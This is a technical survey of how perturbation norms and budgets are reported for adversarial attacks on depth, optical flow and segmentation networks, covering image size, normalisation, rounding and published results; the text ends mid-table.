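# Perturbation norms as a measure of attack cost in depth, segmentation and other per-pixel predictions

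## Perturbations, norms and per-pixel predictions

An adversarial attack on an image-processing neural network is a small, deliberately computed change to the input image that makes the network's output wrong. The array of changes is called the perturbation, written δ. Researchers treat the size of δ as the cost of the attack, and consider a network more robust if it takes a larger δ to make it fail. They measure this size with a norm, a formula that reduces the array to a single number. Several norms are in use, and they often rank the same perturbations differently. Most of the conventions for using them come from image classification, where the network gives one label per image, and are less suited to networks that make a prediction at every pixel.

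### The image, the network and the attacker

A colour image x of height H and width W has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, so it is a list of n = 3 × H × W numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1. A small 640 × 192 image has n = 368,640. The perturbation δ is a list of the same length, and the attacked image is x + δ, with every value kept between 0 and 1.

Dense prediction networks return a value or label for every pixel. Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel, using a single image. Optical flow estimation predicts how far each pixel moves, horizontally and vertically, between two consecutive video frames. Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a class, such as road, car or person. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) point out in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* that depth and flow networks have much the same output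 structure as segmentation networks. All three produce an array covering the whole image, whereas a classifier produces a single label.

In most of this work, the attacker has white-box access, which *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar, 2020) describes as complete information about the network. With this access, the attacker can use backpropagation, which normally trains a network by adjusting its weights, to adjust the image while keeping the weights fixed. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value in the image would increase the loss, a chosen measure of damage.

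The standard attack method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it against segmentation networks. Each iteration moves every colour value a small step in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. If the accumulated perturbation exceeds its permitted size, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest permitted one. Each attack runs for 300 iterations.

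### Four measures of size

A perturbation of an image with only four colour values could change one value by 0.04, or each of the four by 0.01.

| Measure | What it computes | (0.04, 0, 0, 0) | (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of non-zero changes | 1 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| L-infinity | largest absolute change | 0.04 | 0.01 |

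The two perturbations have the same L1 norm. The concentrated one has twice the L2 norm, because squaring gives large changes more weight, and four times the L-infinity norm (the upper-bound norm), but it has the smaller L0 norm. The gaps widen with the size of the image. If two perturbations have equal L1 norms, but one changes a single value and the other is spread evenly over n values, their L2 norms differ by a factor of √n and their L-infinity norms by a factor of n. For the 640 × 192 image, those factors are about 607 and 368,640.

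L0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves it unchanged. Its unit also needs checking, because L0 can count pixels or colour values. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the number of perturbed pixels. Counting colour values instead could give a result up to three times as large for the same δ.

The L-infinity norm ignores how many pixels a perturbation changes. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, note that a change of ε in the top-left pixel has the same L-infinity size as a change of ε across the entire image, although a person would hardly call the two equal. They consider the norm a reasonable but arbitrary choice. The usual argument for it is that digital cameras round off small differences, so changes below some threshold should not matter.

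Alemi and colleagues say that the ideal measure of a perturbation would be how easily a human observer notices it, and that norms are a substitute. In a small experiment, they attacked networks trained to discard more or less of the information in their input, trying to turn ten handwritten zeros into ones. As the networks discarded more, the attack needed perturbations with a smaller L0 count but larger L2 and L-infinity norms. Whether those networks had become harder to attack therefore depends on which norm is used.

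### Degrees of failure

An attack on a classifier either changes the label or doesn't, so the smallest perturbation that works is clearly defined. In classification, it therefore makes sense to use the norm of that perturbation as a single measure of how hard an image is to attack.

An attack on a segmentation network usually flips only some of its thousands or millions of labels. Matyasko and colleagues used street and household photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset to attack a network that its developers had hardened by training it on adversarial examples. Without an attack, the network labelled 92.7% of pixels correctly. Accuracy fell to 88.7% with an L-infinity limit of 4/255 (four steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files), 72.8% at 8/255 and 30.7% at 12/255. These results do not define a limit at which the attack succeeds.

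Depth has even less of a threshold, because each pixel's value can be off by any amount and the errors can be anywhere in the image. In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) computed perturbations that bring the whole predicted scene closer to the camera, move only the vehicles, or erase a single car.

Those are all targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a particular wrong output and tries to produce it. An untargeted attack aims only to make the output differ from the original output or from the truth. The PGD formulas of Cai and colleagues differ only slightly between the two, with the untargeted attack increasing the loss between the prediction and the original output and the targeted attack decreasing the loss between the prediction and the desired output. Alemi and colleagues observe that targeted attacks on classifiers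 usually need larger perturbations, because moving an image across the nearest decision boundary is no longer enough.

The distinction matters for reading error figures, since the same formula can run in opposite directions. For depth, the absolute relative error is

ARE = average over pixels of |predicted depth − target depth| ÷ target depth.

If the target at some pixel is 10 m and the network predicts 11 m, that pixel has a relative error of 0.1. Wong and colleagues compute ARE against the attacker's target, so a low value means a successful attack. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a study of attacks through the camera's optics, measures relative error against distances from a laser scanner, so a successful attack raises it. Neither average shows which pixels are wrong. An ARE of 0.05 can mean that every pixel is off by 5%, or that a tenth of the pixels (one lorry, say) are off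 by 50% and the rest are perfect.

For flow the standard figure is the average endpoint error:

AEE = average over pixels of √((u − u′)² + (v − v′)²),

where (u, v) and (u′, v′) are the two displacements under comparison. A pixel with predicted motion (3, 4) and a target of no motion contributes an error of 5 pixels. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, use AEE twice over. Measured between the attacked flow and the attacker's target, it gives the strength of the attack, and small means strong. Measured between the attacked flow and the network's own unattacked flow, it gives the robustness of the network, and small means robust.

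They leave the true flow out, partly because nobody knows the true flow of a perturbed frame pair and partly because they want to keep accuracy and robustness separate. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) argues that an imperceptible perturbation does not change how anything in the scene moved, so its attack maximises endpoint error against the true flow where that is available. That seems right for faint noise, but the case for separating accuracy from robustness still holds, because error against the true flow mixes the attack's damage with mistakes the network was already making.

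Segmentation papers mostly report pixel error and mean intersection-over-union (mIoU). Pixel error is the share of pixels with the wrong label, or one minus pixel accuracy. To compute mIoU, the number of pixels that belong to a class in both the prediction and the ground truth is divided by the number that belong to it in either, and this ratio is averaged over classes. An attack that erases a small class raises pixel error only slightly but lowers mIoU a lot. For example, if an image has 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels and an attack makes the network label everything road, pixel error is only 10%, but mIoU is 45%, the average of 90/100 for road and 0/10 for pedestrians.

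For targeted attacks, Cai and colleagues instead use a pixel success ratio, the percentage of pixels in the target region that receive the desired label. It excludes pixels outside that region.

### Three ways to pose the attack

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, describe an attack as two goals pursued at once, a damaging output and a small perturbation, which pull against each other. There are three common ways to settle the conflict:

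- Budget: maximise damage(δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
- Minimum norm: minimise ‖δ‖ subject to damage(δ) ≥ τ.
- Weighted sum: minimise ‖δ‖ − λ · damage(δ).

Here ‖δ‖ is the attacker's chosen norm, and damage is any of the error measures above or a smooth substitute for one. For a targeted attack, damage is instead closeness to the target.

With a budget on the size of the perturbation, the attacker learns how bad the output can get within that limit. Schmalfuss and colleagues argue that this is the sensible form of attack for optical flow. A small perturbation is unlikely to produce an arbitrarily large deviation in the flow, and nobody can say beforehand whether a network can output a given target, but the attacker can control the perturbation's size.

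The minimum-norm form measures the smallest perturbation that causes a given amount of damage. For classifiers it is arguably the more informative of the two forms. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) finds a smallest perturbation for each image, and the share of images whose smallest perturbation exceeds ε is the network's accuracy under attack at budget ε, for every ε. In dense prediction, the damage threshold τ has to be chosen first. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) starts from one constraint per pixel, over two million for a full-size image from the Cityscapes street-scene dataset, and counts an attack as successful once it satisfies 99% of them. The size of the perturbation needed to flip 99% of the pixels does not determine the size needed to flip half.

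The weighted sum fixes neither the size of the perturbation nor the damage it does. The weight λ sets how much one counts against the other, and the attacker finds the best compromise for that weight. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) lists two well-known classification attacks of this type, Carlini and Wagner's (C&W) and EAD. C&W searches over the weight to reduce the perturbation, but Rony and colleagues note that such a search cannot handle a separate constraint at every pixel. They also describe an attack on medical image segmentation that fixed the weight at 1, which led to large perturbations.

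A formula with a weight in it is not always of this third kind. Schmalfuss and colleagues, for example, solve the budget problem by minimising a loss plus a heavily weighted penalty that is zero until the perturbation exceeds its budget.

For a single image and a perfect attack, sweeping ε in the budget form and sweeping τ in the minimum-norm form would trace the same curve of damage against perturbation norm. Real attacks are imperfect, so the distance a minimum-norm attack returns is only an upper bound on the true minimum, as Scionis and colleagues stress. By the same logic, the damage found within a budget is a lower bound on the worst case, and it can be far below it. On the same hardened Pascal VOC network, with the same budget of 12/255, Matyasko and colleagues' plain PGD attack left 53.1% of pixels correct, while their improved attack left 30.7%.

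### Limits, reported norms and losses

The budget is the limit an attacker sets on a perturbation's norm before running the attack. The realised norm is the size of the finished perturbation, measured in that norm or any other. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) observes that attacks like PGD typically end on the boundary of the budget, so the realised norm often equals the budget when both are measured in the same norm.

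Perturbations of the same size in one norm can differ in size in another. For example, (0.01, 0, 0, 0) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) both have an L-infinity norm of 0.01, but their L1 norms are 0.01 and 0.04. In general, a perturbation with n values and an L-infinity norm of ε can have an L1 norm anywhere from ε to nε. Wong and colleagues' depth study limits the L-infinity norm and reports the L1 norm afterwards. Schmalfuss and colleagues compared their L2-limited attack with an older one that accepts only an L-infinity limit. They could only record the L2 norm that the older attack produced, so the two sets of measurements were not taken at the same L2 norms.

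A norm that the attack did not try to keep small is weak evidence of how large a perturbation is needed, because a different attack might have done the same damage with a smaller one. Even when an attack minimises one norm, the others can give a different impression. Alemi and colleagues used an L2-minimising attack to make networks classify photographs as "soccer ball". The average L2 norm was 6.7 times as large for their information-discarding network as for a comparable ordinary one, and the average L-infinity norm was 5.1 times as large. The attack reached its target on only 17 of 30 images for the information-discarding network, compared with all 30 for the ordinary one.

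An attack's budget can limit things other than changes in colour. *SegPAR* (Song et al., 2026) studies sparse attacks on segmentation, which change few pixels, and plots mIoU against sparsity level, an L0-type limit. It also matches attacks by query budget, the number of times an attack may run the network, counting one query by an attacker without gradients as equal to one gradient update by an attacker with them. The query budget limits computation and does not measure the size of δ.

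The label "L1" can also refer to two different things in the same paper. An L1 norm on the input adds up changes to colour values, while an L1 loss on the output adds up differences between predicted and desired depths. The loss guides the attack but doesn't limit the perturbation. Wong and colleagues' algorithm minimises an L1 difference in depth, divided by the target depth, while clipping each colour change to an L-infinity limit. They use the L1 norm of the perturbation only to report results. Schmalfuss and colleagues' flow attack similarly uses L2 both to limit the perturbation to the input and to measure each pixel's endpoint error in the output.

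## How image size, colour scale and averaging change a reported norm

On a 640 × 192 colour image with values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.02 lets an attacker change all 368,640 colour values by up to 5.1 grey levels, where a grey level is one step on the 0-to-255 scale. An L2 budget of 0.02 can change only 26 values by one grey level each, and an L1 budget of 0.02 can change only five. A reported norm of 0.02 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which norm was used. Benchmarks don't all use the same one. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) runs its segmentation attacks under both L-infinity and L2 limits, and *DispBench* (2025), a tool for testing networks that match stereo image pairs, leaves the attack parameters to the user. Even when a paper names its norm, the number depends on the image size, the colour scale and any averaging.

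### Bounds between the norms

For any perturbation of n values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n · ‖δ‖∞.

The first two steps are equalities when the attacker changes a single value, and the last two are equalities when every value changes by the same amount. With n = 368,640, √n is about 607, so a cap of 0.02 per value allows an L2 norm of up to about 12.1 and an L1 norm of up to about 7,373.

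An L2 norm of 12.1 could come from a faint change of five grey levels across the whole image, or from 147 values changed from 0 to 1.

The upper limits grow with the image. Wong and colleagues took photographs of about 1242 × 375 pixels from KITTI, a driving dataset, and shrank them to 640 × 192 before attacking. Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, used 640 × 256 for attacks on the whole image and 1280 × 384 for attacks with a small patch. With a cap of 0.02, these sizes give:

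| Image size | Colour values, n | Largest L2 norm | Largest L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 192 | 368,640 | 12.1 | 7,373 |
| 640 × 256 | 491,520 | 14.0 | 9,830 |
| 1242 × 375 | 1,397,250 | 23.6 | 27,945 |
| 1280 × 384 | 1,474,560 | 24.3 | 29,491 |

With a fixed cap on the change to each pixel value, doubling the sides of an image multiplies the largest possible L1 norm by four and the largest possible L2 norm by two.

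A cap ε on the change to each value can allow more damage in a larger image, because the attacker has more values to change. To a first approximation, the attacker can raise the loss by at most ε times the L1 norm of its gradient, by moving every value by ε in the more damaging direction. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures, this norm grows as √n, where n is the number of input values. Doubling the sides of the image would then double the possible increase in loss under the same cap. The proof applies to networks at initialisation, so it doesn't give a rate for a trained depth network.

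### Averages per value

Dividing the L1 norm by n gives the mean absolute change. Dividing the L2 norm by √n gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change. Both are then on the same scale as the cap, and image size drops out of the limits:

‖δ‖₁ / n ≤ ‖δ‖₂ / √n ≤ ‖δ‖∞.

PCFA, the optical flow attack of Schmalfuss and colleagues, corrects for image size in its limit, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₂ · √(2IC), where I is the number of pixels in a frame, C is the number of colour channels and 2 is the number of frames. For a pair of 1242 × 375 RGB frames, a budget of ε₂ = 0.005 allows an uncorrected L2 norm of up to about 8.4.

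Schmalfuss and colleagues describe ε₂ = 0.01 as an average distortion of 1% of the colour range. This is an RMS average, so the mean absolute change can be much smaller. If an attacker changes one value in a hundred by 0.1 and leaves the rest alone, the RMS change is 0.01 but the mean absolute change is 0.001.

The choice of average matters most for concentrated perturbations. To put a patch attack on PCFA's scale, Schmalfuss and colleagues assume that the patch changes every value it covers by the same amount b. The RMS change over the whole frame is then b · √(P/I), where P and I are the numbers of pixels in the patch and the frame. Their patch is 102 pixels across and covers about 1.75% of a KITTI frame. They guess that b is between 3% and 30% of the colour range, which gives an RMS change of 0.40% to 3.97%. The mean absolute change for the same patch would be b · P/I, about 0.05% to 0.53%.

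Papers may also divide by different counts when averaging. Dividing by the number of pixels instead of the number of colour values makes the mean absolute change three times as large and the RMS change √3 times as large. Some papers label what looks like an average simply as a norm. For example, Wong and colleagues report L1 norms such as 0.0160, which is far too small to be a plausible sum over a whole image.

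### Budgets in grey levels

Wong and colleagues used caps of 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 for depth. Schrodi and colleagues used the same four for flow, and *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* used them for stereo. The defence paper also used 8/255 for depth, 10/256 for flow, and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for segmentation. Matyasko and colleagues used caps up to 12/255 for segmentation in 2026. The table's fourth column gives the largest whole number of grey levels by which a single value can change within the cap.

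| Published budget | Type | Grey levels | Largest whole-level change | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | cap | 0.51 | 0 | depth, flow, stereo |
| 0.005 | cap | 1.28 | 1 | depth, flow, stereo |
| 0.01 | cap | 2.55 | 2 | depth, flow, stereo |
| 0.02 | cap | 5.10 | 5 | depth, flow, stereo |
| 2/255 | cap | 2 | 2 | segmentation |
| 4/255 | cap | 4 | 4 | segmentation |
| 8/255 | cap | 8 | 8 | depth, segmentation |
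| 10/256 | cap | 9.96 | 9 | flow |
| 12/255 | cap | 12 | 12 | segmentation |
| 0.0005 | RMS (PCFA) | 0.13 | no limit per value | flow |
| 0.005 | RMS (PCFA) | 1.28 | no limit per value | flow |
| 0.05 | RMS (PCFA) | 12.75 | no limit per value | flow |

The defence paper's depth cap is more than one and a half times the largest cap in the 2020 depth study. Its flow cap is nearly twice the largest of the four that Schrodi and colleagues used for perturbations computed for a single pair of frames. For universal perturbations, which have to work on many pairs, Schrodi and colleagues used caps as high as 0.5, or 127.5 grey levels. The two entries of 0.005 equal the same number of grey levels, but only the first is a limit on each individual value.

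### Rounding to 8 bits

An 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the clean value is already whole, rounding to the nearest whole number erases any change smaller than 0.5, which is about 0.00196 on the 0-to-1 scale.

The 0.002 cap is just over half of one 8-bit level, which is 1/255, or about 0.0039. No 8-bit image except the original satisfies the cap, because a file can't store a change smaller than one level. Schrodi and colleagues' attack moves values in steps of 0.002, so at this cap a changed value has moved by 0.51 levels. Saving the image with rounding turns that into a full level and almost doubles the perturbation. Wong and colleagues' steps are proportional to the gradient, so many of their changes can be smaller than the cap, and rounding would erase nearly all of those. Software that truncates values instead of rounding would erase the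 upward changes and turn the downward ones into a full level.

Rounding distorts a perturbation less, relative to its cap, when the cap is larger. At a cap of 0.005, every change becomes either zero or one level (1/255). At 0.01 and 0.02, rounding moves a value by at most half a level, which is about a fifth and a tenth of the cap. If the cap and the attack's steps are both whole multiples of 1/255, rounding can leave the changes intact. The defence paper's depth attack takes steps of 2/255, so without a random starting point it produces only whole-level changes. Its flow attack takes steps of about 2.5 levels, and rounding shifts some of those changes by nearly half a level.

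An RMS budget doesn't determine how much of a perturbation survives rounding to whole grey levels. At PCFA's smallest budget, 0.13 grey levels, a perturbation spread evenly over the image would be lost completely, but the same budget is enough to change about one value in 62 by a full level.

All of this assumes that the clean values are whole numbers. Some software produces fractional values when it resizes an image, and then even a tiny change can push a value across a rounding boundary. A change of 0.3 levels would do so for about three values in ten. The perturbation is also computed for the resized image, so an attacker who wanted to alter the original photograph would have to compute a different one.

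The best measurements of how much rounding weakens attacks come from classifiers. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) ran 20 published attack tools and found that 14 lost some of their successes when the results were converted to whole numbers. On 100 photographs, the success rate fell from 100% to 10% for the C&W attack and from 100% to 23% for DeepFool, which also looks for very small perturbations. An iterative attack with whole-level steps lost none. For a one-step attack on handwritten digits, Bu and colleagues removed a small loss by changing only the budget, from 0.3, which is 76.5 levels, to 76/255.

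Carlini and Wagner had been much less worried about rounding. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they wrote that it slightly degrades their attack, and that they could repair the damage by searching nearby whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time. They counted successes only after this processing. Bu and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings, which may explain much of the disagreement. The attack in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) incorporates rounding from the start, choosing whole-number changes that are hard to detect but still fool the classifier.

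If an attack weakens when the image is rounded for storage, that particular perturbation was fragile, and an attacker who accounts for the rounding might do better. In depth or flow, the attack would usually weaken gradually as the output drifts back from the attacker's target, whereas a classifier's label flips back all at once. Rounding probably affects minimum-norm attacks on segmentation more, since some of their thresholds are below one grey level.

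Saving an image also clips values below 0 or above 255. Wong and colleagues' published algorithm clips the perturbation to the cap but does not clip the attacked image, so the saved perturbation could be smaller than the computed one at very bright or dark pixels.

### Input normalisation

For most networks, a preprocessing step takes colour values from 0 to 1, subtracts a mean m and divides the result by a scale s. A perturbation δ to an image x becomes (x + δ − m)/s − (x − m)/s = δ/s, so the mean cancels out but the scale remains.

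Bu and colleagues list three conventions for converting a photograph's stored pixel value, i, into a network input. One attack tool uses i/255 − 0.5, while the software library Keras uses 2i/255 − 1 for one network and i minus the dataset mean for others. A change of 0.02 at the network's input is 5.1 grey levels under the first convention, 2.55 under the second and 0.02 under the third.

In their 2020 depth study, Wong and colleagues tested VNL, a network for indoor scenes whose preprocessing multiplies both the image and the perturbation by about five. A cap of 0.02 on the image therefore becomes roughly 0.1 at the network's input. They kept the same four caps for VNL, reasoning that the perturbation's size relative to the image hadn't changed. This is the right choice for comparing changes to images, because a cap of 0.02 applied after the scaling would have let the image change by only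 about one grey level.

If preprocessing scales each colour channel differently, a single perturbation budget at the network's input becomes three different budgets on the image. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images, avoids this ambiguity by defining its budgets on the raw 0-to-1 values. For networks with standardised inputs, it converts both the budget and the step size to the standardised scale.

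Incorrect normalisation can change the result without changing the perturbation's nominal size. Schrodi and colleagues found that an earlier patch attack by Anurag Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the inputs of the flow network FlowNetC to between −1 and 1, which didn't match the network's training. With the correct normalisation, the average endpoint error (AEE) against the true flow fell from 94.51 to 52.66 pixels under a patch 102 pixels across, and from 197.00 to 51.99 under one 153 pixels across. FlowNetC was still vulnerable, but the larger patch no longer caused a larger error.

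### One budget, several images

Flow and stereo networks take two images, so a budget can apply to each image separately or to both together. The choice matters for the L1 and L2 norms but not for L-infinity, because the largest change in the pair is within the cap exactly when the largest change in each image is. PCFA's L2 budget is joint, so an attacker could use all of it on one frame, whose RMS change would then be √2 times ε₂. With ε₂ = 0.005, that is an RMS change of 1.8 grey levels in one frame and none in the other. A separate limit of ε₂ on each frame would prevent this.

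Even with an L-infinity cap, the reported norm can depend on which images the attacker may change. The defence paper's flow attack perturbs only the first frame, with a cap of 10/256, or almost 10 grey levels. Averaged over both frames, its RMS change can be at most about 7.0 grey levels and its mean absolute change about 5.0. PCFA can also add one shared perturbation to both frames, and counting both copies makes its uncorrected L2 norm √2 times as large as counting one.

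### What a paper has to state

For another researcher to reproduce a norm, a paper has to give:

- the norm, whether it is a total or an average, and what the average divides by (pixels, colour values or frames);
- the colour scale, and whether the budget applies before or after normalisation, with the constants used;
- the height, width and number of channels of the array that the attack changed, after any resizing or cropping;
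- which input images the attack changed, and whether they shared a budget or a perturbation;
- whether the attack clipped and rounded the finished image, and whether the reported norm and output error come from before or after that step;
- the budget and the realised norm as separate numbers, and the method of averaging over test images. Two equally large images with RMS changes of 0.01 and 0.03 have a mean of 0.02, but the RMS change over all their values together is 0.022.

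## The upper-bound norm: limiting the change to each pixel

An upper-bound (L-infinity) cap is the easiest perturbation limit to enforce because it applies to each colour value separately. If a value has changed by more than the cap ξ, the attacker reduces the change to ξ. The 2020 depth study by Wong and colleagues uses such a cap, as do most of the other depth attacks described below.

### The 2020 depth study

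Wong and colleagues attacked depth networks, mainly Monodepth2, on 200 street scenes from KITTI. They chose the version of Monodepth2 trained on stereo pairs because it predicts distances in metres. The target of each attack is a complete depth map. For example, if the attack is meant to make a scene look 10% farther away, the target is the network's own prediction multiplied by 1.1.

The perturbation starts at zero, and the attack repeats three operations 500 times:

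1. Clip every value of the perturbation to between −ξ and ξ.
2. Run the network on the perturbed image and compute the loss, which is the difference between predicted and target depth, divided by the target depth.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, multiply it by a step size η, and subtract the result from the perturbation.

A final clip brings the perturbation back within the cap. Each image took about 12 seconds on one graphics card. Running the attack for 800 or 1,000 steps made little difference to the error.

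For each of their four caps, from 0.002 to 0.02, Wong and colleagues tried seven step sizes between 0.1 and 10 and kept the best. For Monodepth2 the best step sizes were 0.1, 1.0, 3.0 and 5.0, so the step size grew fifty-fold while the cap grew tenfold. Some tuning of this kind is necessary. If the gradient for one colour value stays at 0.00004, a step size of 0.1 moves the value by 0.002 in 500 steps, so raising the cap to 0.02 would change nothing. With a step size of 5.0, the value reaches 0.02 after 100 steps. Each point on the study's curves of error against cap therefore comes from a separately tuned attack. This is a sensible way to estimate how much error an attack can cause under each cap, but someone who repeated the study with a single step size could get quite different curves.

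### The error of an attack that does nothing

A low absolute relative error (ARE) against the target isn't necessarily impressive, because some targets are close to the original prediction. If the network originally predicts a depth d at some pixel, the target is (1 + α)d, and the attack has no effect, then

ARE = |d − (1 + α)d| ÷ (1 + α)d = |α| ÷ (1 + α).

The depth cancels out, so the relative error is the same at every pixel and on average. It is about 9% (0.10/1.10) for a target 10% farther away and about 11% (0.10/0.90) for one 10% closer.

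| Target | ARE with no effect (farther / closer) | ARE at cap 0.002 | ARE at cap 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% scaling | 4.8% / 5.3% | about 1% | under about 0.5% |
| 10% scaling | 9.1% / 11.1% | about 3% | under about 0.5% |
| 30% scaling | 23.1% / 42.9% | beyond its limit | about 1% |
| 45% scaling | 31.0% / 81.8% | beyond its limit | under 2% |

At a cap of 0.002, the attack removes roughly two thirds to three quarters of the error for the 10% targets. If the remaining 3% error were spread evenly, the scene would look about 6.7% farther away instead of 10%. A 3% error would be a poor result for a 5% target, where the error is about 5% without any attack. At a cap of 0.02, the attack removes about 95% of the error for the 10% targets.

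These averages don't show how the error varied with distance. When Wong and colleagues grouped the errors into 5-metre bins, they found most of the error at around 10 metres.

### How far each cap can scale a scene

Each cap limits how far an attack can scale the scene. Wong and colleagues found that a cap of 0.002 allows scaling of up to about 15% with reasonable error, and a cap of 0.005 allows up to about 20%. A cap of 0.01 allows 30% with an ARE below 5%. A cap of 0.02 allows 30% with an ARE of about 1% and 45% with an ARE below 2%, although the results vary much more between images at the larger scales. (A later passage in their supplement gives the cap for the 45% result as 0.01, apparently a misprint.) Very roughly, a tenfold increase in the cap triples the scaling an attacker can achieve.

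For the two smaller caps, ARE rises by about 4 percentage points for every further 5 points of scaling beyond the limit, roughly as it would if the predicted scene stopped moving. A scene stuck at 15% farther has an ARE of 4.2% against a target of 20% farther, 8.0% against 25% and 11.5% against 30%. So setting a target beyond the limit probably gains the attacker nothing, at least when the aim is to make the scene look farther away.

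At large scales, making a scene look farther away generally gave a lower error than making it look closer. Part of this difference must come from the formula, since ARE divides by the target depth and closer targets have smaller depths. An attack with no effect has an error of 23% against a target 30% farther and 43% against one 30% closer. The raw errors therefore don't show that networks resist one direction more than the other.

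### Flipped scenes and single categories

The hardest target for Monodepth2 was the original depth map flipped upside down. Even at a cap of 0.02, the ARE was about 15%, and in the failed cases parts of the cars and road stayed at the bottom of the depth map. Wong and colleagues suspected that the network had learned from driving scenes that nearby things are low in the picture. When they tested it on upside-down photographs, it still predicted short distances for the bottom half, which was now sky. For the indoor network VNL, a vertical flip was easier to produce than a horizontal one, though they tested it on only 20 images.

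For flips, the error when an attack has no effect depends on the scene. Suppose the target swaps a patch of road 8 m away with a building 40 m away. If the attack does nothing, the prediction is 40 m where the target is 8 m, an error of 400%, and 8 m where the target is 40 m, an error of 80%. The average is 240%. An attack that reduces this to 15% has changed the output far more than one that scales the scene by 10% almost perfectly. ARE at a fixed cap measures how close the attack came to its target, which depends only partly on how much it changed the prediction.

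The baseline also helps in interpreting the results for single categories of object. For 10% scaling, the error was about 6% for people and traffic signs but only about 1% for vehicles and vegetation. These figures are presumably averages over each category's own pixels. People fill so little of a street scene that an attack with no effect would have an error of almost zero averaged over the whole image, and an optimiser that starts from no perturbation would be unlikely to end at 6%. If the averages do cover only the category's own pixels, the attack removed between a third and a half of the error for people and signs, and about 90% for vehicles and vegetation.

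### Why DAG did worse at the same cap

Wong and colleagues compared their method with Dense Adversarial Generation (DAG), which Cihang Xie and colleagues had developed for segmentation and object detection. Wong's group adapted DAG to depth and tested it under the same four caps. DAG consistently had a higher error, and its results generally varied more.

DAG's objective has two parts, one that pushes the output away from the original prediction and one that pulls it towards the target. In segmentation these work together. The class probabilities at a pixel add up to one, so lowering the probability of "road" leaves more for the other classes, including the target. Depth has no such constraint, so a prediction can move away from the original depth indefinitely, including past the target.

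For example, take a pixel with an original prediction of 10 m and a target of 11 m, and let f be the new prediction. The loss |f − 11| is lowest at 11 m. Adding a term that rewards moving away from the original gives |f − 11| − |f − 10|. This falls from 1 to −1 as f goes from 10 to 11 m, then stays at −1 for every greater depth, so a prediction of 15 m has the same loss as one of 11 m. With squared differences, the combined loss simplifies to 21 − 2f, which keeps falling as f increases past the target. Wong and colleagues call this overshooting, and their method avoids it by dropping the second term.

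Both attacks could change every colour value by up to the same amount, so the gap in error comes from each attack's objective and how well the attack optimised it. DAG's higher error therefore isn't evidence that the network is more robust.

### One cap, several attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) attacked four networks with different backbones, the part that extracts features from the image. They capped the change to each pixel at 16, evidently in grey levels, which is 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale and about three times the largest cap used by Wong and colleagues.

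They used three methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every colour value by the full cap in one step, in the direction of the sign of its gradient. Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) takes 20 steps of one grey level and clips the result. The momentum version (MI-FGSM) also carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) in metres against measured depth, so a higher number means a more successful attack.

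| Backbone | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.22 | 11.54 | 35.05 | 32.37 |
| VGG-16 | 4.42 | 11.50 | 37.40 | 36.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.17 | 11.58 | 42.27 | 38.37 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.70 | 12.54 | 25.25 | 24.52 |

FGSM does by far the least damage, even though it changes almost every pixel by the full cap and so has about the largest L1 and L2 norms that the cap permits. Which network seems weakest also depends on the attack. ResNet-101 has the highest error under FGSM and the lowest under both iterative attacks.

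Zhang and colleagues also ran targeted attacks to make the model predict a distance of 100 m for nearby cars, people and riders. With the ResNet-50 backbone, the average predicted distance of these objects rose from about 21 m to 25 m under FGSM and to 79 m under I-FGSM.

The ranking of attacks can also depend on the cap. Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, attacked six networks, including Monodepth2, with caps of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Besides FGSM, they trained a second network to generate perturbations that corrupt the depth network's internal features. One version produces a single pattern for all images, and another produces a new pattern for each image. Monodepth2's RMSE was 4.91 m without an attack, and the attacks raised it to:

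| Attack on Monodepth2 | Cap 0.01 | Cap 0.05 | Cap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.50 m | 6.18 m | 6.89 m |
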